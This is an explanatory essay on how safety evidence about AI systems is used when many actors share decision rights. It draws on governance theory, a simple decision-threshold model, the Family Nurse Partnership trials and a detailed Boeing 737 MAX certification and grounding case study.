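# Using safety evidence when many actors share the decisions about AI

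## Safety evidence, decentred governance and polycentric governance

Safety evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is information that bears on whether the system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes test results, incident reports, audits, field data from deployed systems, and structured arguments that tie such material together. The definition specifies a use because whether a system is safe enough depends on what it is used for. For example, a language model may be safe enough to summarise meeting minutes but far from safe enough to recommend an insulin dose.

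A developer is the organisation that trains a model or builds a system. A deployer uses the system in its own work or service, as a hospital does when it buys software that reads X-rays. Much of the public argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers run evaluations on these models to test what they can do, what they tend to do, or how well their safeguards hold. Testers often probe the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should block. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test models. Some developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. They split this broad claim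 into narrower ones and attach evidence to each.

Safety evidence does not affect whether an AI system is released or stopped until someone with a decision right acts on it. A decision right is the legal or practical power to train, release, distribute, buy, use, restrict or stop a system. Many parties hold such rights over a single AI system, and scholars of politics and law have two terms for such arrangements. In decentred governance, knowledge and power are spread among many public and private actors, so no centre controls the outcome. In polycentric governance, several decision centres are formally independent but affect and take account of one another. The terms overlap, but governance by firms and agencies that ignored each other would be decentred without being polycentric.

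### Who decides what about one model

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model on rented chips and sells access to it through cloud platforms, and a hospital builds the model into its patient records system. The rights over the model are divided roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who can make it | What they usually know |
|---|---|---|
| Train | The developer's leadership, as far as investors' money and the chip supplier allow | Internal forecasts and tests of earlier models |
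| Release | The developer, under whatever conditions the law sets | Its own evaluations, and those of any outside testers it admits |
| Distribute | Cloud platforms, app stores and sites that host models | Mostly what the developer publishes |
| Buy | The hospital's managers and purchasing staff | Sales material, certificates, perhaps a local trial |
| Use | The doctor or nurse at the screen | The patient, and how the tool behaved last week |
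| Restrict | The developer (safeguards, closed accounts), the hospital (settings, permissions), a regulator with the legal power | Usage logs, local incidents and formal reports respectively |
| Stop | The developer for a model it hosts, the hospital for its own installation, a court or regulator by order | Whatever has reached them by then |

Some of these powers are not written in any statute. For example, no law gives a nurse a veto over hospital software, but a nurse who distrusts the tool can ignore it, which is a decision about safety. An actor can also lose a power it had. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it within minutes, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall them all.

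The right-hand column causes more trouble than the middle one. The developer can read its logs but does not see the patient, while the hospital sees the patient but has no access to the developer's unpublished tests. A regulator may have the strongest formal power but depend on both of them for nearly everything it knows.

### The single decision-maker, and why the picture fails

Calls for "evidence-based" policy usually assume a simpler process than one in which many actors share decisions. *The myth of 'evidence-based policymaking' in a decentred state* (Cairney, 2020) describes that process in its pure form: a small group of elected policymakers at the top uses its values to identify a problem, and neutral staff gather all the facts. The group chooses the solution with the greatest benefit, public servants carry it out, and analysts measure the result before the next round begins. Textbooks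 draw this as a cycle that runs from agenda setting to evaluation and then to a decision to keep or end the policy.

Paul Cairney, a political scientist at the University of Stirling, accepts the picture as a standard for comparison. But he objects that scientists and commentators treat it as something governments could achieve with more scientific literacy or political will. He gives two reasons why they could not.

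One is bounded rationality, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. People at the centre cannot cleanly separate facts from values, rank their aims consistently, collect all the relevant information, or process it if they had it. They use rules of thumb and settle for a choice that is good enough. Their scarcest resource is attention. Policymakers can follow only a tiny share of what they are responsible for, so they ignore most of the decisions that others take in their name. Better research does not solve this problem, because a minister who receives ten thousand pages of test results has no more time to read them.

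The other reason is that policymakers work in an environment they only partly understand and do not control. Cairney breaks it into five elements. Many actors make or influence choices, at many levels of government. Each venue has its own rules, some unwritten, including rules about what counts as evidence. Networks of officials and specialists form around each issue and listen to some sources more readily than others. Established beliefs limit which solutions people will consider. Events, especially crises, shift attention from one problem to another. People in different parts of this environment therefore treat the same evidence differently.

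Cairney attributes the survival of this mistaken picture to elections. British parliamentary politics rests on a story about accountability, in which voters know who is in charge and therefore whom to reward or blame. Ministers have a reason to give up control, because they cannot run everything, and a reason to keep it, because they will be held responsible anyway. They do both, in no consistent pattern. Talking about evidence-based policy helps them look as if they are in control.

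Cairney synthesises existing policy theories and illustrates them with examples from the UK and Scottish governments. He does not measure how much control any government has, and he acknowledges that a few theories leave the centre more room for strategy than his own account does. His argument needs some adjustment for AI companies, because a chief executive can halt a training run with an instruction, while most ministers lack such direct control over a school or a clinic. Cairney's point about an uncontrollable environment is therefore weaker inside a single firm, although it applies in full once the model is released. His point about attention applies in full both before and after release.

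### Decentred regulation

Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, arrived at a similar view from the study of regulation. In *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, Black (2002) starts from the usual meaning of regulation, in which the state sets legal rules and punishes those who break them. Specialists call this command and control. It assumes that the state can command, that only the state does so, and that causes are simple enough for a rule to have its intended effect. Critics say that it fails in four ways: legal rules may be too crude a tool, the government may know too little to diagnose the problem, officials may apply the rules badly, and the regulated may lack the motive to comply or officials the motive to enforce the rules in the public interest. Black concedes that much of this criticism attacks a straw man, but she wants to know what replaces the assumptions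 behind command and control.

Her replacement has five features, the first of which is complexity. Social problems arise from interacting causes, some of them unknown, whose importance changes over time. If hospital software gives dangerous advice, the causes may include the training data, the way the hospital set up the tool and a rota that left one tired doctor to check its output.

Fragmentation is the feature that bears most directly on evidence. Black argues that no single actor, industry included, has all the knowledge that a solution needs. This goes further than the old complaint that industry knows more about itself than government does, because it means that gaps would remain even if firms gave regulators all their files. Some of the theorists she draws on hold an even stronger view: each institution understands the others through its own categories, so there is no neutral version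 to transfer. One can see the difficulty without going that far, since an engineer reads a test report as a failure rate and a lawyer reads the same report as a question of liability. Power is also fragmented, and the state holds only some of it.

Black calls her third feature autonomy, or ungovernability. Firms and professions keep developing in their own way whether or not anyone intervenes, and when someone does, they respond in ways the rule-maker did not intend. She cites the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who described three ways an intervention can go wrong: the target ignores it, it wrecks the target, or it wrecks the body that intervenes.

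The parties therefore need each other, and Black calls this fourth feature interdependence. She sees both government and society as having problems and solutions, whereas in the older view, society has the problems and government has the solutions. An AI regulator needs a developer's data, and a developer may need the regulator's approval before hospitals will buy its product. Black's last feature is that the line between public and private is no longer clear. For example, credit-rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's and Moody's have no official authority over governments but influence government decisions by grading government bonds.

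Regulatory strategies that follow from this analysis combine public and private actors, use several tools together and work indirectly, by changing how others interact. The state's role may range from full participation to a threat in the background. Black (2001), in *Decentring regulation*, observed that some writers treat self-regulation as the answer to the limits of state control, while others treat it as something governments must learn to regulate. Disputes over AI companies' voluntary safety policies reflect much the same disagreement.

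Black herself points out a weakness in the account. Once regulation is no longer defined as something the state does, it is hard to say where it ends. The widest definition in use covers every form of social influence, intended or not, and she finds it very little help in analysis. If a purchasing contract, a newspaper story and a professional habit all count as regulation, it becomes difficult to say which body received a safety warning and had a duty to act on it.

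### Polycentric governance: the claims

Polycentric governance is an older idea and, on the whole, a more hopeful one. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied it to politics in 1961, writing about American metropolitan areas, where dozens of towns and districts overlapped. *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges* (Thiel, 2017) starts from their definition, which begins with "many centers of decision-making which are formally independent of each other". The centres work as a system only to the extent that they take each other into account, which they can do by competing, by making contracts and cooperating, or by going to a central body to settle a conflict. The three left it to observation whether the centres in a given place did these things, and declined to judge in advance whether many jurisdictions would do better than one.

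Later writers were less careful. Thiel distinguishes polycentricity as a description (there are many centres) from polycentricity as a normative theory (many centres, under the right rules, will produce good results). He notes that policymakers now recommend polycentric governance without making clear which they mean or why it is desirable. The same mistake could easily be made in AI policy, where many bodies have a say over a frontier model but do not necessarily form a working system.

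Advocates of polycentric governance expect it to work well largely because of research by Elinor Ostrom, who received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for her work on shared resources. She found communities sharing resources such as fisheries and forests that had written, policed and revised their own rules for generations. Economists had expected people to ruin such resources unless someone imposed property rights or an outside authority. Advocates draw three main claims about polycentric systems from this kind of work. First, people close to a problem know things about it that a distant authority does not, and can fit the rules to local conditions. Second, several centres can try different rules at the same time, so one centre's mistake need not affect them all, and the others can copy whatever works. Third, the centres watch each other, so someone notices and corrects errors.

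Parallel trials protect people only if a failure stays where it happens. A bad rule in one lobster ground harms only that ground. But when thousands of deployers rely on one model, a flaw in the model reaches all of them at once. Having many deployers doesn't protect against this, because at the most important level, the model itself, they are all running the same trial.

*Policy Evaluation in Polycentric Governance Systems*, a chapter on climate policy, describes several obstacles to mutual correction. To learn from a neighbour, a centre has to know what the neighbour did and how it turned out. Collecting that information takes resources and mostly benefits others, so, as with other public goods, the incentive to provide it is lacking. Officials are also busy, established interests prefer the status quo, and a centre may not want to hear that someone else's method is better, because it would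 then have to change its own. Richard Rose, a political scientist cited in the chapter, argued that people look for lessons elsewhere only when they are dissatisfied with what they have. By that argument, a developer satisfied with a product that sells well would not look for lessons from others.

The chapter also explains that monitoring takes less effort when the conduct is easy to see and the rule is plain. Fishermen can see one another's boats, but carbon dioxide is invisible, so climate policy relies on instruments, estimates and indicators, and governments dispute the numbers. Misuse of an AI model inside a customer's private account is more like carbon dioxide emissions, because others cannot easily see it.

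For these reasons, even sympathetic scholars keep a place for some higher authority. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge identified four jobs for such an authority in Elinor Ostrom's work. It can threaten to impose a solution if the parties find none, supply neutral information, provide a place to negotiate, and punish those who break the agreement. A state often, but not always, does these jobs. Ostrom thought that local bodies could do part of the work by pooling money for research that none of them could afford alone. She saw value even in a newsletter about what had worked and why.

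### Polycentric governance: the record

Baldwin, McGinnis and Kellner (2023), in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance*, tried to find out whether the claims hold. They and a fourth colleague collected 179 empirical, peer-reviewed articles published between 2006 and 2020 and closely read the 112 that examined polycentric governance itself rather than just mentioning it. Water and climate were the most common subjects. About half of the 112 assessed performance in some way.

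The results are mixed. Many case studies found that polycentric arrangements improved the sustainable use of a resource or the ability to adapt. Others found them ineffective, harmful to third parties or a threat to the authority of local users, a worry raised repeatedly in studies from the global South. Nearly a dozen studies reported that the arrangements created room for experiment and learning, but at least five warned that experiment does not happen by itself and depends on links between the actors. At least a dozen studies associated polycentric governance with higher coordination costs, at least eight found weak accountability, at least seven found that it could shut out marginal groups, and at least four found it open to manipulation by powerful interests.

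These counts are not success rates, because researchers choose cases that interest them. Most of the articles rest on qualitative case studies, and the typical one covers two years or less, a short time for judging a claim about long-run adaptation. Few of the articles set out to test the claimed benefits, and none directly tested whether successful adjustments build up over the years into a stock of usable options. Thiel's earlier review of 36 papers on environmental governance found similar gaps, including a lack of work on how a system's overarching rules and the nature of the problem shape the outcome.

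A recurring finding is that systems with scattered authority tended to adapt well where the centres had effective ways to coordinate and exchange information. One study found that without them the system did not adapt. The few long studies suggest that feedback matters too. Baldwin and colleagues describe a comparison of two lobster fisheries, in which Maine let fishers change the rules in response to results. In Nova Scotia such feedback was weaker, and the governance system declined over time. This literature covers subjects far from AI, such as forests and dams, so it would be rash to apply any particular finding to AI. It is safer to draw the general lesson that having many decision-makers does not ensure that a system adapts well, and that much depends on how they coordinate and exchange information.

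Even when information passes between organisations, it may not reach the people who make decisions. Gerlak (2024), in *Knowledge is not power*, examines who learns when organisations in a polycentric system meet in several forums at once. Specialised staff were more likely to learn, because they formed communities around particular policy issues. Executives were less likely to, which the study attributes to their incentives, resources and position in the system. So the people who understood the evidence best often lacked the power to decide. The study proposes training, and institutions that build trust between decision-makers and specialists. The pattern fits Cairney's point about attention, since executives have the widest responsibilities and so the least time for any one of them. It is also evidence against a common assumption in AI governance, that a regulator has "received" a finding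 once its technical staff have read it.

### Three ways to spread a proven practice

When there is good evidence that a practice works in one place, a government may want to spread it everywhere else. Cairney describes three consistent ways to do this. Each combines a view about what counts as evidence with a view about who should be in charge.

Uniform roll-out, which he labels implementation science, places randomised controlled trials and systematic reviews of them at the top of a hierarchy of evidence. The government introduces the same programme in every area and insists on fidelity, meaning that local staff deliver it as the trials specified, in the right dose, so that evaluators can measure its effect. Supporters of storytelling reject this hierarchy. Practitioners and service users describe their experiences and invite others to learn from them, and local people keep control. My Home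 Life, a programme for care homes in England and Scotland, comes close to this. The improvement method lies between the two. A central body picks out promising practices from a mixture of evidence and trains practitioners, who adapt the practices to their own area and collect comparable data as they go. Scotland's Early Years Collaborative used this method.

All three have counterparts in AI. A rule that every developer must run the same evaluation and reach the same score is a uniform roll-out. Engineers who publish an account of an incident for their peers are telling stories. A national body uses the improvement method when it trains hospitals to test AI tools on their own patients and asks them to record the results in a common format.

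Cairney's example of uniform roll-out is the Family Nurse Partnership, in which specially trained nurses visit young first-time mothers at home from early pregnancy until the child is two. David Olds and colleagues developed the programme in the United States and tested it in three randomised trials, in Elmira, New York (400 women), Memphis, Tennessee (1,139) and Denver, Colorado (735). The results made the programme famous. A fifteen-year follow-up in Elmira found fewer reports of child abuse and neglect among visited families. In Memphis, visited mothers had fewer second pregnancies within two years, and their children had fewer medical encounters for injuries. Few social programmes had better evidence, and the UK and Scottish governments adopted this one as a standard package. Later evidence complicated the case for it.

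England then ran its own trial, a step governments often omit. In the Building Blocks trial, Robling and colleagues (2016, *The Lancet*) recruited women aged 19 or under at 18 sites and randomly assigned 823 to the programme plus usual care and 822 to usual care alone. They chose four main outcomes. Smoking late in pregnancy was the same in both groups, at 56%. Average birthweight was 3,217 grams with the programme and 3,197 without it, a difference well within chance. In both groups, 66% of the women had another pregnancy within two years. By the age of two, 81% of children in the programme had visited an emergency department or stayed in hospital, against 77% of the others, a difference that could also have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that the programme had added no short-term benefit on these measures and that the evidence did not justify continuing it. Some secondary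 measures, such as mothers' reports of their children's language, slightly favoured the programme. A later follow-up found no effect on maltreatment but somewhat better readiness for school.

The English and American results can both be right, because a trial measures the difference between a programme and whatever the comparison group receives. Every pregnant teenager in England could already see a midwife and a family doctor free of charge, and received visits from a health visitor after the birth. Poor mothers in Elmira in the late 1970s had much less. The programme may have been equally good in both countries but had less to add in England. Building Blocks cannot confirm this explanation because it did not vary the usual care, and differences between the mothers may also have contributed.

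An AI tool can go wrong in the same way even when its tests have no faults. Suppose a sound trial shows that software catches cancers that a single radiologist misses. A hospital where two radiologists already read every scan will gain less from it, and may gain nothing. Safety results are just as hard to apply in new settings. A safeguard's success against one company's users is weak evidence that it will hold against users with different motives. The buyer needs to know what the developer compared the system with, but reports seldom make this prominent.

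Uniform roll-out still has an advantage. Because England kept the programme the same everywhere, it could discover that the programme was not working as hoped. Cairney describes a contrasting case, Sure Start, an earlier British scheme for young children. The government drew inspiration from trials of Head Start in the United States, then encouraged local areas to redesign what they offered. Advocates of trials later complained that nobody could evaluate the policy because nobody could say any longer what it was. Local freedom has advantages, but it makes results harder to compare. The improvement method tries to keep some comparability by asking everyone to collect the same data.

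The trial also did not settle what happened next. Around the time the results appeared, responsibility for commissioning the service in England moved to local councils. With access to the same paper in *The Lancet*, some councils ended the service, others kept it, and Scotland went on to expand it.

### When the same evidence supports opposite decisions

Disagreements like the one in that story sometimes arise because somebody misread the paper. But two actors can also accept the same evidence, reason correctly and still reach different decisions, as some simple arithmetic shows.

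Let p be the probability that a system will cause serious harm if it stays in use, H the size of that harm in money, and C the cost of restricting the system. Leaving it alone costs p × H on average. Restricting it costs C for certain. An actor who wants the lower expected cost should restrict when

p × H > C, or equivalently when p > C / H.

The ratio C / H is the actor's decision threshold, the probability of harm above which it prefers to restrict.

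Suppose a developer and a regulator both accept, from the same tests, that the risk is 1%, and both put the cost of restricting the system at 50 million. The developer counts 1 billion of harm, so its threshold for restricting is 50 million divided by 1 billion, or 5%. The risk is well below that, and the developer's expected loss from carrying on is 10 million, so it carries on. The regulator counts 20 billion of harm, which gives it a threshold of 0.25% and an expected loss of 200 million, so it wants the system stopped.

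They don't disagree about the tests and may differ only in whose losses they count. If an accident would cost society 20 billion and the developer expects to pay 1 billion of it, each has calculated correctly from the losses it counts. A liability rule that made the developer pay more than 5 billion would bring its threshold below 1%, and it would then stop too, without any new evidence.

How a body should act on its safety evidence depends on what other bodies will do with theirs. The simple rule assumes that a restriction prevents all of the harm, which is often false where many actors hold decision rights. If a rival sells a similar system and most customers would switch to it, a restriction might prevent only a fifth of the expected harm. The regulator's threshold for restricting the system then rises from 0.25% to 1.25%, so at a risk of 1% it too should leave the system alone, unless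 it can also restrict the rival.

The rule also shows when further testing is worth the money. Suppose a new evaluation flags 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A flag raises the probability of harm from 1% to about 14%, which is above both thresholds, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.21%, which is just below both. The developer and the regulator agree in either case. Now suppose a weaker evaluation flags half of the dangerous systems and a fifth of the safe ones. A flag raises the probability only to about 2.5%, and a clean result lowers it only to about 0.6%. Both figures lie between the thresholds of 0.25% and 5%, so the developer carries on and the regulator objects whatever the test finds.

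More precise tests take time to build, and the system stays in use while they are developed. An actor can act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence while harm may occur, a choice that writers on AI policy call the evidence dilemma. The developer and the regulator will also disagree about how long to wait, because the regulator counts twenty times as much potential harm from each month of delay as the developer does.

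## Many aviation regulators and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX passenger jets crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. National regulators then grounded the model, each under its own legal powers, and most let it fly again between November 2020 and the end of 2021. The case is useful for studying safety evidence because investigators have worked out what was wrong with the aircraft and much of who knew what, and when.

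The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote from company records, agency documents and interviews. It argues a case against both Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so its documents and dates are more reliable than its conclusions.

### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

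The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing wanted it to feel like its predecessor so that existing 737 pilots would need little new training, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down and kept doing so while the pilots tried to raise it.

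The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, but its own engineers did only part of the checking. US law lets the agency delegate certification work, and since 2005 it has done so through the Organization Designation Authorization programme. A manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA, examining tests and analyses and deciding whether a design meets the rules. The FAA should review new or safety-critical features itself and leave well-understood ones to the unit. Other countries also delegate, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than officials do.

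In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. That high share alone proves little, because high shares were normal. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. It matters more that some of the work delegated to Boeing concerned a new system that could move the controls by itself.

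In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the unit's employees said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House committee's staff found several cases in which these employees did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to.

### What each party knew before March 2019

Boeing had the most relevant evidence and had it first. In a simulator session in late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react to this kind of fault within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but has found no record that it told the FAA.

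Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system and later changed the design during flight testing. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports the inspector general's finding that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Gerlak's finding that specialists learn things that never reach the people with authority applies here within a single agency.

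Airlines and pilots knew the least about MCAS. Boeing had removed it from the flight manual, and American pilots learned of it only after the first crash. At a meeting in November 2018, their union told Boeing that the pilots who died had not known the system was on the aircraft. Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that had the first crash, also lost useful evidence. The day before the crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they survived by switching off the motor that MCAS was driving. The captain logged the warning lights but did not record that the crew had switched off the motor, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

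Foreign regulators mostly knew what the FAA knew, or less. Under international aviation rules, the country where a manufacturer is based takes the lead in certifying its aircraft. Other countries then validate the certificate, usually by checking selected items rather than repeating all the tests. Bilateral agreements set out how far each side may rely on the other. This saves much duplicate work, but it also meant that many countries could adopt a mistaken assumption about pilots from the original certificate. Brazil's regulator was reportedly an exception because it listed MCAS among the differences pilots had to study, but it too let the aircraft fly.

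### The FAA's risk estimate

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to deal with the fault, without naming MCAS. On 3 December FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving the MCAS software unchanged.

They used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the FAA applies when a reported event needs further study. The National Academies list its inputs as potential hazards, fleet age, fleet use, the statistical distribution of failures and past outcomes. In outline, the expected number of accidents is

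flights remaining × chance of the fault per flight × chance that the crew fails to recover.

For the last term, the FAA assumed that one crew in a hundred would fail. With an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, the estimate was 15.4 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. The House committee gives that life as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at about 45. The accident estimate was far above 0.02, the level above which the FAA must issue at least a directive, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

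A review board in Seattle considered the estimate on 11 December. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying with the directive in force while Boeing rewrote the software. Officials expected the rewrite to take until July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

A careful official could have defended the decision despite the estimate of 15.4 accidents. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 accidents is about one per 9,350 aircraft-years. The 387 aircraft in the fleet by March 2019 would accumulate about 226 aircraft-years in seven months, which gives a 2.4% chance of a crash before the fix, or 1.6% if the fleet lasts 45 years. Nobody has shown that the FAA reasoned this way. But most of the 15 predicted crashes were far in the future, when the fleet would be much larger, and everyone expected Boeing to have fixed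 the software by then.

The result depended most on the assumption about how often crews would fail to recover, and the FAA had less evidence for this than for any other input. If one crew in ten failed, the same calculation would give 154 accidents and roughly a one-in-five chance of a crash before July. By December 2018, two crews had encountered the fault in service and one of them had crashed. In a Boeing test, the company's pilot had also reacted too slowly, but the FAA apparently did not know that.

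Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer quoted by The Columbian, said that TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". An FAA representative told the Washington Examiner (*‘Clear from the beginning’*) that such analyses often overstate the danger. The MAX analysis almost certainly understated it. Two crashes in under two years by a small, new fleet are very hard to reconcile with a rate of one accident in 9,350 aircraft-years, although a single further crash would not refute an estimate of 2%.

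It is also unclear how widely the estimate was shared. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House staff that he was not familiar with its details, and the agency refused to tell the committee who had known of it. The committee first made it public on 11 December 2019, FlightGlobal reported. There is no sign that foreign regulators had it when they decided whether to keep the aircraft in service after the first crash.

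### Four groundings in three days

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Regulators then made their decisions in quick succession.

| Authority | Date of grounding | Evidence it cited |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March | Two recently delivered aircraft of one type had crashed soon after take-off |
| European Union | 12 March | At that stage, nobody could exclude a common cause |
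| Canada | 13 March | Satellite tracking showed similar flight paths, which the transport minister called inconclusive |
| United States | 13 March, 3 p.m. | Refined satellite data and wreckage from the crash site |

Britain, France, Germany and others had acted on their own authority on 12 March. Canada moved a few hours before the United States.

The FAA had spent those days defending the aircraft. On 11 March it told other regulators that it had no data to draw conclusions from. On the evening of 12 March its acting head, Dan Elwell, said that no foreign authority had given it data that would justify a grounding. As far as the record shows, he was correct. China and the EU had not discovered anything about MCAS that the FAA did not know. They were willing to ground the aircraft at a lower probability of a common fault than the FAA was, so the regulators disagreed about decision thresholds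 and the burden of proof.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the aircraft sooner because the accidents looked alike. One engineer drafted an estimate that the risk was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, which an official expressed as a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. Managers never reviewed the estimate, because it lacked detailed flight data. West Hawaii Today's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) presented this as managers overruling their experts, whereas AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* read the same findings as showing that the agency was waiting for data. The two accounts differ less than their headlines suggest, since the aircraft kept carrying passengers while the FAA waited.

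The sources also disagree about the draft. The FAA told Fox Business that it had "completed" a second risk assessment on 12 March (*Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*), but the inspector general described an assessment of that date as unfinished.

A call from Boeing changed the FAA's mind on 13 March. The company showed officials the overlaid traces of the two flights. It also reported that a part found in the wreckage showed the wing flaps had been retracted, which is the only position in which MCAS operates. Bahrami told House staff that he walked straight to Elwell's office and said they had to ground the fleet. The FAA acted quickly on this evidence but had waited for the manufacturer to supply it.

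### Separate approvals to fly again

The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after twenty months. It required new software that compares both sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act. It also required wiring changes and simulator training for pilots. Brazil lifted its own grounding order within days.

Canada let the aircraft return to service on 20 January 2021 and the EU on 27 January, each after its own review and test flights. Both added conditions that allowed pilots to silence a falsely triggered stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, by pulling its circuit breaker. The shaker had run on one side during both accident flights, and the two regulators thought it distracting. They also restricted the use of the autopilot on certain precision approaches. Boeing agreed with the European agency to develop a further check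 on the sensors for later installation. China issued its technical approval in December 2021, but its airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

All these regulators had studied the same redesigned aircraft, but the FAA did not require the stick-shaker procedure. Two years later, Congress required Boeing to add both a way to silence the warning and the extra sensor check to the whole MAX fleet, on a schedule tied to the certification of a later model. This is a fairly clear example of the benefit that advocates of polycentric governance promise, that one centre can try a stricter rule and another can then adopt it.

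Separate reviews also protected against a weakness in the American one. A Republican-led inquiry by the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator trials during recertification testing. The trials tested how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, which the earlier risk estimate had misjudged.

### The joint review, the 2020 law and delegation in 2026

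In June 2019 the FAA commissioned an outside review of how it had certified the flight control system. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, included the FAA, the US space agency NASA and regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019). It delivered its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), in October.

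According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's work on MCAS because it knew too little about the system and had limited involvement in overseeing it. The FAA had assigned too few specialists. Disconnected groups each received fragments of information about MCAS, so nobody could easily see what the system might do. The rules for modified aircraft made this worse by directing attention to each change and the areas it affected. They did not require anyone to examine how a small change could alter the behavior of the whole aircraft, including its crew.

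The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process and still produced a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA's unfinished review of February 2019 had also found no violation of the certification rules.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's command, and penalizes them for concealing it. The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical systems. It also approves the members of a manufacturer's delegated unit, and the law forbids supervisors to interfere with their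 work. These provisions address the failures in this case quite closely. Congress also ordered a study of TARAM, in which the National Academies made thirteen recommendations, as Flying reported.

The law kept delegation, and in 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. The agency's treatment of finished aircraft has varied more. After the crashes, it took back the job of issuing each new MAX its individual airworthiness certificate. When a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA halted the expansion of MAX production (FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*). In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again, in alternate weeks.

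Auditors still doubt that the FAA handles evidence well. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes "not effective". An April 2026 audit concerned an engine device that can send oil fumes into the aircraft after a bird strike. According to Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026), the FAA's Corrective Action Review Board had not fully resolved several concerns that accident investigators raised. A board of the same name considered the MCAS estimate in 2018. The auditors again found that the agency had followed its policy, but they added that "further assessment is warranted", according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

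### Did independence correct the error, or did reliance spread it?

On one reading, the FAA had come to serve Boeing, the company it regulated, and independent regulators abroad corrected it. The House committee's staff call the FAA's behavior regulatory capture and cite managers who sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on another model. In a draft staff survey from 2020, 56% of the FAA's certification employees said outside influence on the agency was too strong and affecting safety.

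But regulatory capture explains less than it seems to. The FAA had grounded Boeing's 787 in 2013 over battery fires. FAA engineers began asking detailed questions about MCAS only in January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. A regulator that does not understand a system may approve it without being captured. The other regulators also had interests of their own. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing its own airliner to compete with the 737.

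A larger problem is that no foreign regulator grounded the MAX in the more than four months between the first crash and the second, although they had the legal power to do so. This was presumably because most of what they knew about MCAS came from Boeing and the FAA. Their independence made a difference only after the second crash gave them evidence that did not depend on Boeing or the FAA.

The other reading, that reliance on one lead regulator let the error spread, fits those earlier years better. By March 2019, 59 airlines were flying the aircraft, and its single-sensor design had passed in every country that accepted it. More thorough validation might still have missed the fault, because Boeing had not told even the FAA about the ten-second test, and other regulators would have asked for the same files. The foreign experts on the joint review learned a great deal from the record in 2019,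 but by then they knew which system to ask about.

Each reading is therefore partly right, but for a different period. Shared evidence spread the error between 2017 and early 2019, and separate legal powers limited the damage from 11 March 2019. Giving more bodies the power to stop a product has its own drawbacks, but it would have helped in those first three days. It would have helped much less in the previous two years unless those bodies could also have obtained Boeing's test results.

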